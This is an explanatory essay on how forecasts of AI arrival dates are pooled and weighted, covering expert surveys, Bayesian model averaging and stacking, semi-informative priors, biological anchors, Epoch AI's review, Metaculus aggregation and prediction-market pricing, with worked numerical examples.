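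The question format may also have contributed. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, at least 15% gave a 0% chance of full automation within 50 years (by 2073). They gave no probabilities for later years, so their values for 2080 and 2100 come entirely from the fitted curves. Some of the cluster near 0 may therefore be extrapolated from answers of 0%. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities tended to give earlier dates, so combining the two formats would widen any gap between the clusters.

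Merging the answers about tasks with those about occupations could itself create two camps, because the median dates are 69 years apart and whether a respondent looked early or late would depend largely on which question they received. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined machines outperforming people at every task while people kept a few jobs, such as the priesthood. In that case, the two questions would concern different events. But the survey's instructions were to ignore aspects of occupations for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, so anyone who reasoned this way was answering a different question. The review's other suggestion is that respondents weren't thinking carefully.

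An analyst could use Adamczewski's published data and code to plot the median dates separately for each question and format. Two groups of dates within a single format of the occupations question would be much better evidence of camps than the existing histograms. For now, the survey shows strong disagreement but doesn't establish an early and a late camp.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* measures how much of the variance in its pooled forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, the share is 51%, which is close to the threshold at which two equally large camps would produce two peaks. If each camp's forecasts are normal with standard deviation σ and the camps' means are a distance d apart, the variance is d²/4 between the camps and σ² within them. The pooled forecast has two peaks only if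 d is more than 2σ, so more than half of the variance must come from disagreement. But a single broad spread of opinion can also produce a share of 51%, and the panel's questions were mostly about quantities such as work hours and drug sales rather than arrival dates.

One question asked the panel's experts to divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The answers could have had two peaks, but the average had only one, with 28% on slow progress, 49% on moderate and 23% on rapid. The panel doesn't seem to split by profession either. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

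Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports two worldviews among 111 AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field infers them from correlations between answers. For example, people who thought future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Such correlations would also arise if experts were spread along a continuous scale with most near the middle. The survey's statement closest to timelines was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.31, compared with 1.41 for answers spread evenly over the five options and 2 for two equal camps at opposite ends. Opinions therefore varied widely, but the experts hadn't divided into two extremes.

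Comparing forecasts published by different groups can also misleadingly suggest camps. 80,000 Hours lists the dates by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance. Four of the dates fall between 2026 and about 2032, and the fifth, from superforecasters, is 2047. But the superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, while the other forecasts date from 2023 to 2025. The groups also used different definitions of AGI. The late date may be due more to when the superforecasters answered than to a lasting difference in outlook.

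Whether forecasters split into camps also depends on the milestone. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of progress. Experts could therefore agree on when a capability will arrive and still split over the date of a milestone that depends on its economic consequences.

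### Individual forecasts with two peaks

If the disagreement comes from rival accounts, some forecasters should be unsure which is right, and their own distributions should have two peaks. One expert on the longitudinal panel described being torn between "competing narratives". In one, AI is overhyped and will run out of good training data. In the other, people are deluding themselves that intelligence is unique to humans or to living things.

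The usual surveys wouldn't reveal that a forecast has two peaks. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to A's account and 40% to B's. Their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles are 2031.4, 2034.7 and 2043.4, which look like those of an ordinary forecast with a long late tail. The beta and gamma curves that the Forecasting Research Institute fits to such answers wouldn't show both peaks either, since a gamma distribution can't have two peaks and a beta distribution can have them only at the ends of its range.

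Asking for the probability of each five-year period wouldn't reveal the second peak either. This forecaster would give 15% to the period from 2035 to 2040, and 14% to each of the next two. Two-year periods would work better, since the forecaster's probability rises from 4.3% for 2038–2039 to 6.3% for 2044–2045. A simpler method is to ask people whether their forecast combines different scenarios, and what date each implies. The lack of two-peaked forecasts in existing surveys is therefore very weak evidence that people don't hold them.

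### Telling rival accounts from noise

Conditional questions are the most direct test. An organizer could ask every forecaster for one date assuming that existing methods suffice and another assuming that a further discovery is necessary. If the early and late camps give similar dates under each assumption, they disagree about which assumption is true, and a two-peaked pool is appropriate, with each peak weighted by the probability of its assumption. A three-to-two majority is a poor substitute for those probabilities because it depends on whom the organizer invited. If the camps remain 13 years apart under both assumptions, they disagree about something other than the need for a discovery.

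A second test is to let the camps exchange reasons and then answer again in private. If they had misread the question or relied on different data, most people should move towards the middle. If they hold rival accounts, those who change their minds should mostly switch to the other camp's date or widen their forecasts to cover both, and few should settle on 2038. The result needs careful interpretation, since people may converge out of politeness or stay apart out of stubbornness. For its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses over the next century. A version about arrival dates would need each participant's full distribution before and after the discussion, because a compromise and a forecast with two peaks can have the same median.

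The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a rough version of this test, with nine months of news in place of a discussion. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked the same people how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The share of these experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. This looks more like convergence than polarisation, but the question was about impact rather than dates, and the two groups were never far apart.

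Asking the same people again in a different format would be an easier way to test for noise. Someone who falls in the early camp when naming years and in the late camp when giving probabilities doesn't hold either camp's view. Adamczewski notes that, because wording affects answers so much, a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of divided.

Near-term forecasts can also help. If A's camp believes that existing methods suffice, it should expect some milestones in the next few years that B's camp does not. Whether those milestones occur would be evidence about which camp is right, and an analyst could adjust the weights long before 2032. If the camps make the same near-term predictions, the next few years will do little to settle which is right.

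## Combining several quantitative models

Models are easier to weight than people, because an analyst can check a model's assumptions and often run it on past data. Analysts usually combine models with a linear pool, which modellers call a mixture. The weights can come from judgment, from how well each model fits the data, or from how well the mixture would have predicted past outcomes.

### Three formulas for the weights

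The simplest method is to ask people how likely each model is to be roughly right. If person j gives model k a credence of c_jk, the analyst rescales each person's credences to sum to 1 and averages them across the m people to get the model's weight:

w_k = (1/m) Σⱼ (c_jk / Σₗ c_jl)

Bayesian model averaging starts with initial weights π_k, which may be judgments too, and multiplies each by the probability that the model gave to the observed data y:

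w_k = π_k p(y | M_k) / Σₗ πₗ p(y | Mₗ)

If a model has unknown parameters θ, this probability is an average over the values that seemed plausible before the data came in:

p(y | M_k) = ∫ p(y | θ, M_k) p(θ | M_k) dθ

The resulting weight is the probability that model k is true, assuming one of the listed models is. The earlier update of the linear pool, in which A's weight fell to about one third because there had been no arrival by 2032, was Bayesian model averaging with two models.

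Stacking instead chooses the weights whose mixture best predicts known outcomes. With the logarithmic score, it maximizes

(1/n) Σᵢ log [Σ_k w_k p_k(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)]

where p_k is the density from model k and y₋ᵢ stands for all the observations except the i-th. Each model therefore has to predict an outcome that the analyst did not use to fit it, which stops a flexible model from earning weight by memorizing the data. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended the method from single-number predictions to whole distributions, with any proper score.

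### Two models of a waiting time

Suppose one model gives an event a 10% chance of happening each year until it occurs, and another gives it 1%. They start with equal weights, and six years pass without the event. The first model gave this a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the second gave it 0.99⁶, or 94%. Bayesian averaging therefore changes the weights to

0.531/(0.531 + 0.941) = 36% and 0.941/(0.531 + 0.941) = 64%

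The combined chance for the next year falls from 5.5% to 4.2%.

Stacking the models' yearly predictions would give the 1% model all the weight. In each of the six years, that model gave a higher probability to what happened, so any weight on the other model would lower the score. Six years without an arrival are far too little evidence to justify that weighting, so stacking needs a record that includes some arrivals.

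With a long record, stacking does better than Bayesian averaging. Suppose the analyst has 200 years of records on comparable events, which occurred in 10 of those years (5%). Each year with an event multiplies the odds in favour of the 10% model over the 1% model by 10, and each year without one divides them by 1.1. After all 200 years, the odds are about 137 to 1, so Bayesian averaging predicts a 9.9% chance for the next year, almost twice the observed rate. Stacking gives the 10% model a weight of 4/9, which makes the combined chance exactly 5%.

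Neither model is right here, and as data accumulates, Bayesian averaging settles on the less wrong one. This is the 10% model if the real rate is above about 4% a year, and the 1% model if it is lower.

### Is one of the models true?

Statisticians call a problem "M-closed" if the process that generates the data is one of the listed models, and "M-open" if the process isn't listed and nobody can write it down. In an intermediate class, "M-complete", people can conceive of the true model but can't use it, perhaps because it is too complex. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that researchers don't entirely agree on where to draw the line between M-open and M-complete.

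The case for Bayesian averaging is strongest in the closed setting, where the list of models includes the true one. If the initial weights and parameter ranges are also right, the method is optimal on average over the situations those assumptions describe. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that stacking would then match it. An analyst who believes that one of the listed models is true and maximizes the expected logarithmic score under that belief should choose the Bayesian weights.

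Outside that setting, Bayesian averaging nearly always eventually puts all its weight on a single model, the one closest to the truth by the logarithmic score. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. As the data accumulate, Bayesian averaging converges on the model with mean 3, while stacking keeps a combination of models. Stacking had the better average score except in extremely small samples. Neither method could recover the true distribution, because no mixture of the candidates equals it.

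They also added extra copies of the model with mean 4. Each copy had its own initial weight, so Bayesian averaging shifted towards that model and its predictions got worse. Stacking was unaffected, because a duplicate adds no new mixtures. Similarly, in the waiting-time example, if the analyst lists the 10% model twice and gives all three entries equal weight, that model's total weight after six years is 53% instead of 36%. Modellers often publish several variants of one idea, so equal initial weights can favour whoever publishes the most.

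A less obvious weakness is that Bayesian weights depend on how widely a model's initial parameter distributions are spread, even when the spread hardly affects the forecasts. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1, and the modeller's initial distribution for it is normal with a standard deviation of 10. Widening that to 100 makes almost no difference to the fitted model, since both distributions are nearly flat over the relevant range. But it spreads the initial probability over a range ten times as wide, so the model's probability for the data falls by a factor of about 10. If two models each had a weight of 50%, making this change to one of them would reduce its weight to about 9%.

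This can cause problems even when the true model is one of the candidates. In another simulation, Yao and colleagues generated outcomes from 15 input variables and fitted 15 models, the first with one variable, the second with two, and so on. The largest model, with all 15, was correct. In large samples almost every method gave it all the weight, but Bayesian averaging did not, because of the initial distributions for the parameters. When each model had only one of the 15 variables, so that none was correct, stacking did best.

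The people who proposed the method ran these simulations, but the mechanism is not in doubt, and other statisticians have justified stacking in Bayesian terms. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that in M-complete problems, stacking approaches the choice a Bayesian would make as the data accumulate. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to treat the list of models as complete. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that the standard software for Bayesian averaging treats it as complete by default. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) switches to stacking because Bayesian weights can concentrate too much on a few models.

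### When fitted weights are not worth having

Yao and colleagues found that stacking could be unstable when there were fewer than five observations per parameter, and that their usual shortcut for calculating the leave-one-out predictions was then poor. Wang and colleagues describe a related finding from decades of single-number forecasts, the "forecast combination puzzle". Simple averages often beat weights that should be better in theory, partly because estimating the weights adds error. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series.

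Averaging the models' quantiles is sometimes better than using a mixture. Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues combined several weather models' forecasts of road surface temperature in Britain, up to a week ahead, in *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020). They first used each model's past errors to turn its forecast into a calibrated distribution. A mixture of these distributions was too wide, as the theorem on linear pools of calibrated forecasts implies, so they averaged the quantiles instead.

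Their other objection to the mixture was that fewer models cover the longer horizons. The part of the mixture's width that comes from disagreement between models therefore changes with the number of models, and drops to zero where only one is left. Models of AI timelines have a similar problem when some stop at 2050 and others at 2100, and a reader could mistake the loss of a model for growing agreement.

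### Semi-informative priors

The data-based methods have little to work with when the event has never happened. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) considers one such event, the arrival of AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they know only how much effort has gone into AI research since 1956 and that it has not yet produced AGI.

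His framework treats each year of research as a trial with an unknown chance of success. A forecaster starts with a first-trial probability of 1/N and lowers it after every failure. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how slowly the estimate falls. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300. He bases it on comparisons with other ambitious research goals, including a list of 11 with a median completion time of 75 years. With v = 1 and 64 failures by 2020, the yearly chance is 1/364, which implies a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

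Each combination of first-trial probability, starting year and definition of a trial is a separate model, and Davidson combines several. He sets the initial weights by intuition and then revises them by Bayesian averaging. With v = 1, a model gives n failures in a row a probability of

(N − 1)/(N + n − 1)

The probability of 64 failures in a row is 9/73 (12%) under a model with a first-trial probability of 1/10, and 99/163 (61%) under a model with a first-trial probability of 1/100. If the two models start with equal weight, their weights are 17% and 83% by 2020.

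| First-trial probability | Weight in 1956 | Weight in 2020 | Yearly chance in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 50% | 17% | 1 in 74 | 18% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 83% | 1 in 164 | 9% |

Updating the weights lowers the combined chance by 2036 from 13% to 10%. Davidson argues that anyone who gives weight to several of these models has to update this way, because fixed weights lead to inconsistent predictions.

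With constant yearly chances of 10% and 1%, as in the six-year example, 64 failures would have left the optimistic model with only 0.2% of the weight. It keeps 17% here because the yearly chance in each of Davidson's models also falls after every failure. By 2020 the optimistic model's yearly chance has fallen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 74, so each further failure counts less against it.

One of the models can be that AGI is impossible. If this model starts with 20% of the weight and the rest goes to a model with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the weight on impossibility rises to 29% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it rises to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 18% to 6%. A forecaster who starts out more optimistic about AGI therefore ends up more convinced that it is impossible. Davidson finds updates this large implausible and takes them as a reason to prefer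 first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

His central estimate starts with a 30% weight on each of three models, which count trials in calendar years, researcher-years and computing power respectively, and 10% on impossibility. It gives an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With the less and more optimistic inputs he considers reasonable, the chance by 2036 ranges from 1% to 18%. The inputs he chose by judgment therefore affect the result much more than the Bayesian update does.

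A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the report, objected that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning and called the resulting prior useless. Davidson argues that his results depend on the inputs, not on research literally being a series of trials. He compared the framework with one in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, and after a few decades the two gave yearly probabilities of AGI within a factor of two of each other.

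The framework also can't represent some reasonable beliefs, such as that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070, because every model in it spreads probability fairly evenly over the trials. Updating the weights doesn't solve the problem of an incomplete list of models, because it can't produce a shape that none of them comes close to.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's biological-anchors model, from 2020, relies on judged weights throughout. It estimates when someone could afford the computation to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the model, no single comparison with biology is obviously right, so Cotra uses six:

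- The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.
- The lifetime anchor is the computation in one human brain from birth to age 32.
- Three neural-network anchors start from the brain's processing power and use observed relationships between a network's size and its training needs. They differ in how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the system has helped.
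- The genome anchor sets the number of adjustable parameters by the size of the human genome.

Each anchor gives a distribution for the required computation, and the model pools these distributions linearly. Their central estimates are far apart. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports them as about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor and 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ for the three neural-network anchors. Cotra gives the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight and reserves 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low, which is a simple way to allow that the list may be incomplete.

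A mixture suits the anchors because they are competing answers to the same question. Weights set by judgment have an advantage over equal weights, which would give half the total to the three neural-network anchors even though they are variants of one idea.

Cotra's weights could change with evidence. Suppose a training run reaches the lifetime anchor's median without producing transformative AI, and the other anchors gave almost no chance of success by that point. The lifetime anchor gave failure a probability of one half, so its weight falls from 5% to 2.6%. The combined forecast barely changes because the lifetime anchor's weight was already small.

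Updating the weights can't correct an error that every anchor shares. The model uses one projection of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to turn all the anchors' requirements into dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the most speculative parts of the model, the anchors themselves and the idea of measuring progress in computation, have held up well, and it looks for the errors elsewhere. It recounts that Davidson published a version in 2023 with an added term for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date. Reweighting the six anchors could not have accounted for that possibility.

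### Epoch AI's review

In a 2022–23 review, Epoch AI combined biological anchors and semi-informative priors with three other models. The dates in the review are now mainly of historical interest, but it includes enough detail for others to check the pooling.

One of the other models estimates what share of the necessary scientific insights researchers have already had, and extrapolates. Another forecasts when a computer could emulate a whole human brain. The third is based on how often the world economy has moved to a faster mode of growth. Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate, and the review averaged the resulting weights.

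| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 28% |
| Economic growth modes | 3% | 8% | 21% | 16% |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 3% |

The linear pool of these models has a median of 2089. The review also covers five judgment-based forecasts, from a survey, a forecasting platform, a team of skilled forecasters and two individuals. It pooled these by averaging their log odds, which gave a median of 2045.

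Epoch AI's appendix justifies the linear pool with a formula:

P(AI arrives) = Σ_k P(assumptions of model k) × P(AI arrives | assumptions of model k)

This is correct if exactly one model's assumptions hold. But Davidson deliberately left evidence about how close researchers are to AGI out of semi-informative priors, and intends others to update the priors with it. They are closer to a starting point for a forecast than to an alternative to biological anchors, and both could be sound given the evidence they use. The whole-brain model forecasts a different event, since transformative AI could arrive without anyone emulating a brain.

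A different rule makes sense for the judgment-based forecasts because each person has already considered many models and arguments, but the choice of rule makes little difference for these five. With the published weights and the printed probabilities, both rules give 57% by 2050. By 2100, log odds give 88% and the linear pool gives 85%.

The same check on the five models does not quite reproduce the published figures.

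| Pool of the five models | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Linear pool of the printed probabilities | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Log-odds average of the printed probabilities | 6% | 24% | 51% |

The differences between the first two rows probably come from curve fitting. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each model's figures and pooled the fitted curves, which don't pass exactly through the printed probabilities. For biological anchors, a least-squares gamma curve that starts in 2022 gives about 13%, 42% and 81% for 2030, 2050 and 2100, instead of 8%, 47% and 78%. The model has half the weight, so half of each error enters the pool. This raises the pooled figures for 2030 and 2100 and lowers the one for 2050, as in the actual rows. The effect is large enough to explain the differences for 2030 and 2050 and about half of the difference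 for 2100.

Rounding does not explain the discrepancy. The staff members' printed weights for biological anchors average 52%, not 50%. However, using the recalculated averages gives 30% by 2050 and 52% by 2100, which puts the 2050 figure slightly further from the published one.

In Epoch AI's combined timelines, the choice of weights affects the probabilities for 2050 and 2100 more than the pooling method does. The staff member with the most confidence in biological anchors gave them 83% of the weight, and the one with the least gave them 14%. A linear pool with the first person's weights gives 41% by 2050 and 69% by 2100, while the second person's weights give 16% and 33%. Switching from linear to log-odds pooling changes the 2050 figure by five percentage points and the 2100 figure by less than one. Epoch warns that its timelines are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the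 pooling method. That warning is more accurate for median dates and late quantiles, since two of the models have medians beyond 2100 and a third has one beyond 3000.

All these calculations assume that one of the five models is right, because the weights sum to 1. An analyst who doubts this can reserve some weight for "none of these", as Cotra does, but then has to decide what to forecast in that case. Reserving 30% and using the judgment-based pool as that forecast would raise the chance by 2050 from 29% to 37%. Some evidence would then count twice, because two of the five judgments draw on the models. Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own model, and another judgment draws on several of the models.

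## How forecasting platforms and markets combine dates

Forecasting platforms and markets publish a new figure whenever someone forecasts or trades, whereas Epoch AI combined its models once. The best-known running forecasts of AGI come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast and accurate forecasters earn points and sometimes prizes.

### Entering a date on Metaculus

Users draw a probability curve with sliders. They can combine up to five logistic curves and choose the weight of each, so someone undecided between two accounts can enter a forecast with two peaks. The usual expert surveys don't allow this.

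Metaculus stores a forecast as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which a guide to its API describes as a list of 201 probabilities at fixed points along the question's range. Each probability must exceed the previous one by at least 0.005 percentage points, so forecasters can't rule out any part of the range. If the upper bound is open, they must also leave at least 0.1% for outcomes beyond the last date, including the possibility that the event never happens.

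The points need not be evenly spaced in years. In the Longterm Wiki's copy of one AGI question, the axis marks include 2030, 2042, 2074 and 2141, which get further apart, as they would on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve that is symmetric on such a scale has a long tail of late dates when plotted in years. The spacing doesn't affect vertical averages or medians.

### From many curves to one

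Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest). It weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n. According to the site, about √N people have to update their forecasts to change the result substantially.

On a large question with 1,800 standing forecasts, the newest 57 or so have half the total weight, and the oldest 900 together have about 0.0003%. The headline year therefore depends mainly on a few dozen of the 1,800 forecasters shown on the page.

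Metaculus calls its combined forecast the Community Prediction and describes it as a median weighted by recency. For a yes-or-no question this is one number, but for a date the site could either take the weighted median of the CDFs at each date or average the CDFs and report the median of the resulting linear pool. The essay *Metaculus and medians* describes the headline figure as the median of an aggregate distribution, which is compatible with either method. A quantile average seems less likely, because the site would first have to convert its lists of probabilities into dates.

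The choice between averaging CDFs and taking their median matters most when opinion is divided or a minority expects the event never to happen. In August 2025, the community curve for the first general AI system put a 1.4% probability on dates after 2199. If the site averages CDFs, forecasters who take "never" seriously can have very little of the weight, because forecasters with 5% of the weight who gave "never" a 30% chance would alone contribute 1.5%. If it takes the median, such forecasters could have almost half the weight without affecting the 1.4%.

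Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by skill and corrected their calibration. For questions resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction, so the extra modelling improved accuracy very little. The site now withdraws forecasts automatically, by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime. For a question that runs from 2020 to 2199, that is 18 years, so the rule has little effect.

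Metaculus's website code is public, so its version history should show how the site combines curves today and whether the formula has changed.

### The two AGI questions

In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. The second question has stricter criteria, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio.

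Earlier copies show how the medians have moved. The 2025 figures come from the question pages, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). For October, the source is a list of related questions on the page by Anthony (2020), who wrote the weakly general question. The Longterm Wiki kept the copies from spring 2026.

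| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| March and April 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved almost 16 months later, from 22 months away to 25 months away. Someone who expects a constant rate of arrival would also move their median 12 months later over a year in which the event didn't happen, so the shift is weak evidence that forecasters have become more sceptical. The forecast wait for the first general AI system shortened from about 6.9 years to 6.2.

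These medians are also less precise than they look. In October 2025, the interquartile range of the community's forecast for the first general AI system ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

### Scores on a question that closes in 2199

Metaculus scores a date forecast by the logarithm of its density at the outcome. It first adds a small uniform density, which limits the penalty when the forecast put almost no probability near the outcome. If the outcome lies beyond an open bound, the site scores the probability the forecast gave to that region, as it would for a yes-or-no question.

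Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a score is an average over the whole period the question was scheduled to stay open. If the event happens early, the score is zero for the time between the event and the scheduled closing date. This keeps the score proper, because otherwise forecasters could gain by exaggerating the chance of the event happening early and lowering it later.

The rule makes the reward for a good AGI forecast very small. Suppose someone forecasts in October 2026 and the first general AI system arrives six years later. Their forecast will have stood for six of the question's 179 years, so they receive about 3% of the score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution and has a maximum of 183 on date questions. This forecaster could therefore receive at most about 6, less than the 14 that forecasters typically earn on such questions. Someone who expects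 "never" would have to wait until 2199 to be proved right. Curiosity and reputation probably motivate honest forecasts more than points do.

### Panels and tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have commonly divided a quantity's range into bins and asked for the probability of each, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel asks for quantiles, fits curves to them and pools the curves linearly. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the two formats. The first and last of its five surveys asked participants the same questions with the formats reversed, which helps separate the effect of the format from differences between people.

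The institute has other tools for combining single probabilities. Its software package *Utilities for Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) offers the geometric mean of the odds, an "extremized" average that moves the result further from 50%, and a mean of the most tightly clustered answers. An organizer could apply any of these to the chance of arrival by a given year, but not directly to a list of dates.

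A simpler procedure is to take the median of each stated quantile separately. With three forecasters like A and two like B, the medians of the three quantiles are 2030.0, 2032.0 and 2034.0. The linear pool of the same five people has quantiles of 2031.4, 2034.7 and 2043.4. The middle half of the probability covers 4 years using separate medians and 12 using the linear pool, so "the median forecaster's range" can be much narrower than the range of the combined forecast.

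Changing the aggregation rule makes less difference when the forecasts are similar. Atkinson took one set of individual AGI forecasts, fitted a gamma distribution to each, and averaged the log odds of the fitted CDFs. This gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2043 and 89% by 2100, which was "pretty similar" to the original method's result.

### One price for one date

Markets combine forecasts through trading, and the kind of contract determines how much of the distribution the prices reveal.

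A scalar contract pays an amount proportional to the outcome. Suppose one pays nothing if the capability arrives at the start of 2025, $1 if it arrives at the start of 2075, and a proportional amount in between. For an outcome T, the payment is

(T − 2025)/50

If traders care only about their average profit and agree on a distribution, the price equals the average payment, which corresponds to the mean date. The linear pool of A and B has a mean of 2038.5, so the contract would cost 27 cents. It would cost the same under the much narrower quantile average, or if everyone were certain of 2038.5, so a single price can't show the spread.

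An example is Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a play-money market that copies the Metaculus question and its criteria. In April 2026 it showed only an expected date, 2036.38, or about May 2036. The Metaculus median a month earlier was September 2032. Manifold's date is almost four years later, but it is a mean rather than a median, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Manifold's traders expected AGI later.

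That comparison is between a mean and a median. A lognormal distribution of the waiting time very closely fits the quartiles that Metaculus published in October 2025. The fitted curve also puts about 1.3% of the probability after 2199, close to the 1.4% from August 2025. Its median is 2033.5, but its mean is about 2041.7 if every date after 2100 counts as 2100. If the curve kept roughly this shape, its mean in March 2026 was around 2040, so Manifold's date was probably the earlier of the two on a like-for-like comparison. The size of the gap is uncertain because the mean depends heavily on the tail.

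*Metaculus and medians* found the same problem in a forecast of monkeypox infections in 2022. The headline median was 248,000, but the mean was 1.7 million with the top 5% of the distribution excluded, and 4.7 million with only the top 1% excluded. The essay argues that the mean is more useful to someone planning for an epidemic, though its author agreed in a discussion below it that the median matters more for the arrival of AGI.

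### Ladders and bins

The prices of several yes-or-no contracts with different deadlines provide more information than the price of a single scalar contract. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the capability arrives by the end of 2030 costs 20 cents, one for 2035 costs 45 cents, and one for 2040 costs 60 cents. Reading the prices as probabilities and subtracting each from the next gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, 25% in 2031–2035, and 15% in 2036–2040, leaving 40% for later or never.

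| Period | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 20 | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 45 − 20 | 25% |
| 2036–2040 | 60 − 45 | 15% |
| After 2040 or never | 100 − 60 | 40% |

The median falls a third of the way through the 2036–2040 period, around September 2037. The prices don't determine a mean, because they don't show what the last 40% of the probability consists of. If all of it fell in 2060, the mean would be about 2044. If it were counted as 2100, the mean would be about 2060.

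A market can also sell one contract for each period, and under a simple assumption its prices are a linear pool. Suppose each trader divides their money among the periods in proportion to their probabilities, which maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. If A and B have $100 each, A puts $84 on arrival before 2035 and B puts $2. Together they stake $86 of the $200 on that period. One of the periods has to win the whole $200, so a contract that pays $1 costs 43 cents, the linear pool's probability. In general,

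price of a period = Σ (trader's money × trader's probability) / Σ (trader's money)

The weights also change as traders lose bets. If the capability hasn't arrived by the start of 2032, A has lost the $50 placed on earlier dates and B has lost about 50 cents. A then has about a third of the remaining stakes, the same weight A would have after a Bayesian update of the linear pool. Real traders don't divide their money this neatly, but the example shows why markets tend to give more influence to people who have been right.

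Markets also let confident people gain more influence by betting more money. *Metaculus and medians* describes the lack of this option as a weakness of Metaculus, where an expert can't outweigh a crowd of casual users in this way. However, a rich trader's mistakes also have more influence.

### Crossed prices and money tied up for years

Prices for different deadlines are sometimes inconsistent. Suppose "by the end of 2030" costs 48 cents and "by the end of 2035" costs 45. Anything that happens by the end of 2030 also happens by the end of 2035, so subtracting the first price from the second would give 2031–2035 a probability of −3%.

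A trader can profit from this by betting on arrival by 2035 for 45 cents and against arrival by 2030 for 52 cents. The pair costs 97 cents and pays at least $1 whatever happens:

- If the capability arrives by 2030, the first bet pays $1.
- If it arrives between 2031 and 2035, both pay, for a total of $2.
- If it arrives later or never, the second bet pays $1.

But the guaranteed profit is only 3 cents, and the trader may have to wait until the end of 2030 for it. That return is less than 1% a year, so the contradiction can persist. An analyst then has to adjust the prices before using them, for example by setting both to their average of 46.5 cents. Metaculus has a similar problem when it splits one question into several, because it combines the forecasts for each part separately and doesn't require the results to add up to 100%.

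Waiting for payment also distorts prices, even when they are consistent. Suppose a trader in October 2026 believes the probabilities from the ladder and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A bet on arrival pays when the capability arrives, while a bet against it pays only at the deadline.

| Deadline (end of year) | Trader's probability | Bets on arrival if the price is below | Bets against arrival if the price is above |
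|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 18 cents | 32 cents |
| 2035 | 45% | 38 cents | 62 cents |
| 2040 | 60% | 47 cents | 77 cents |

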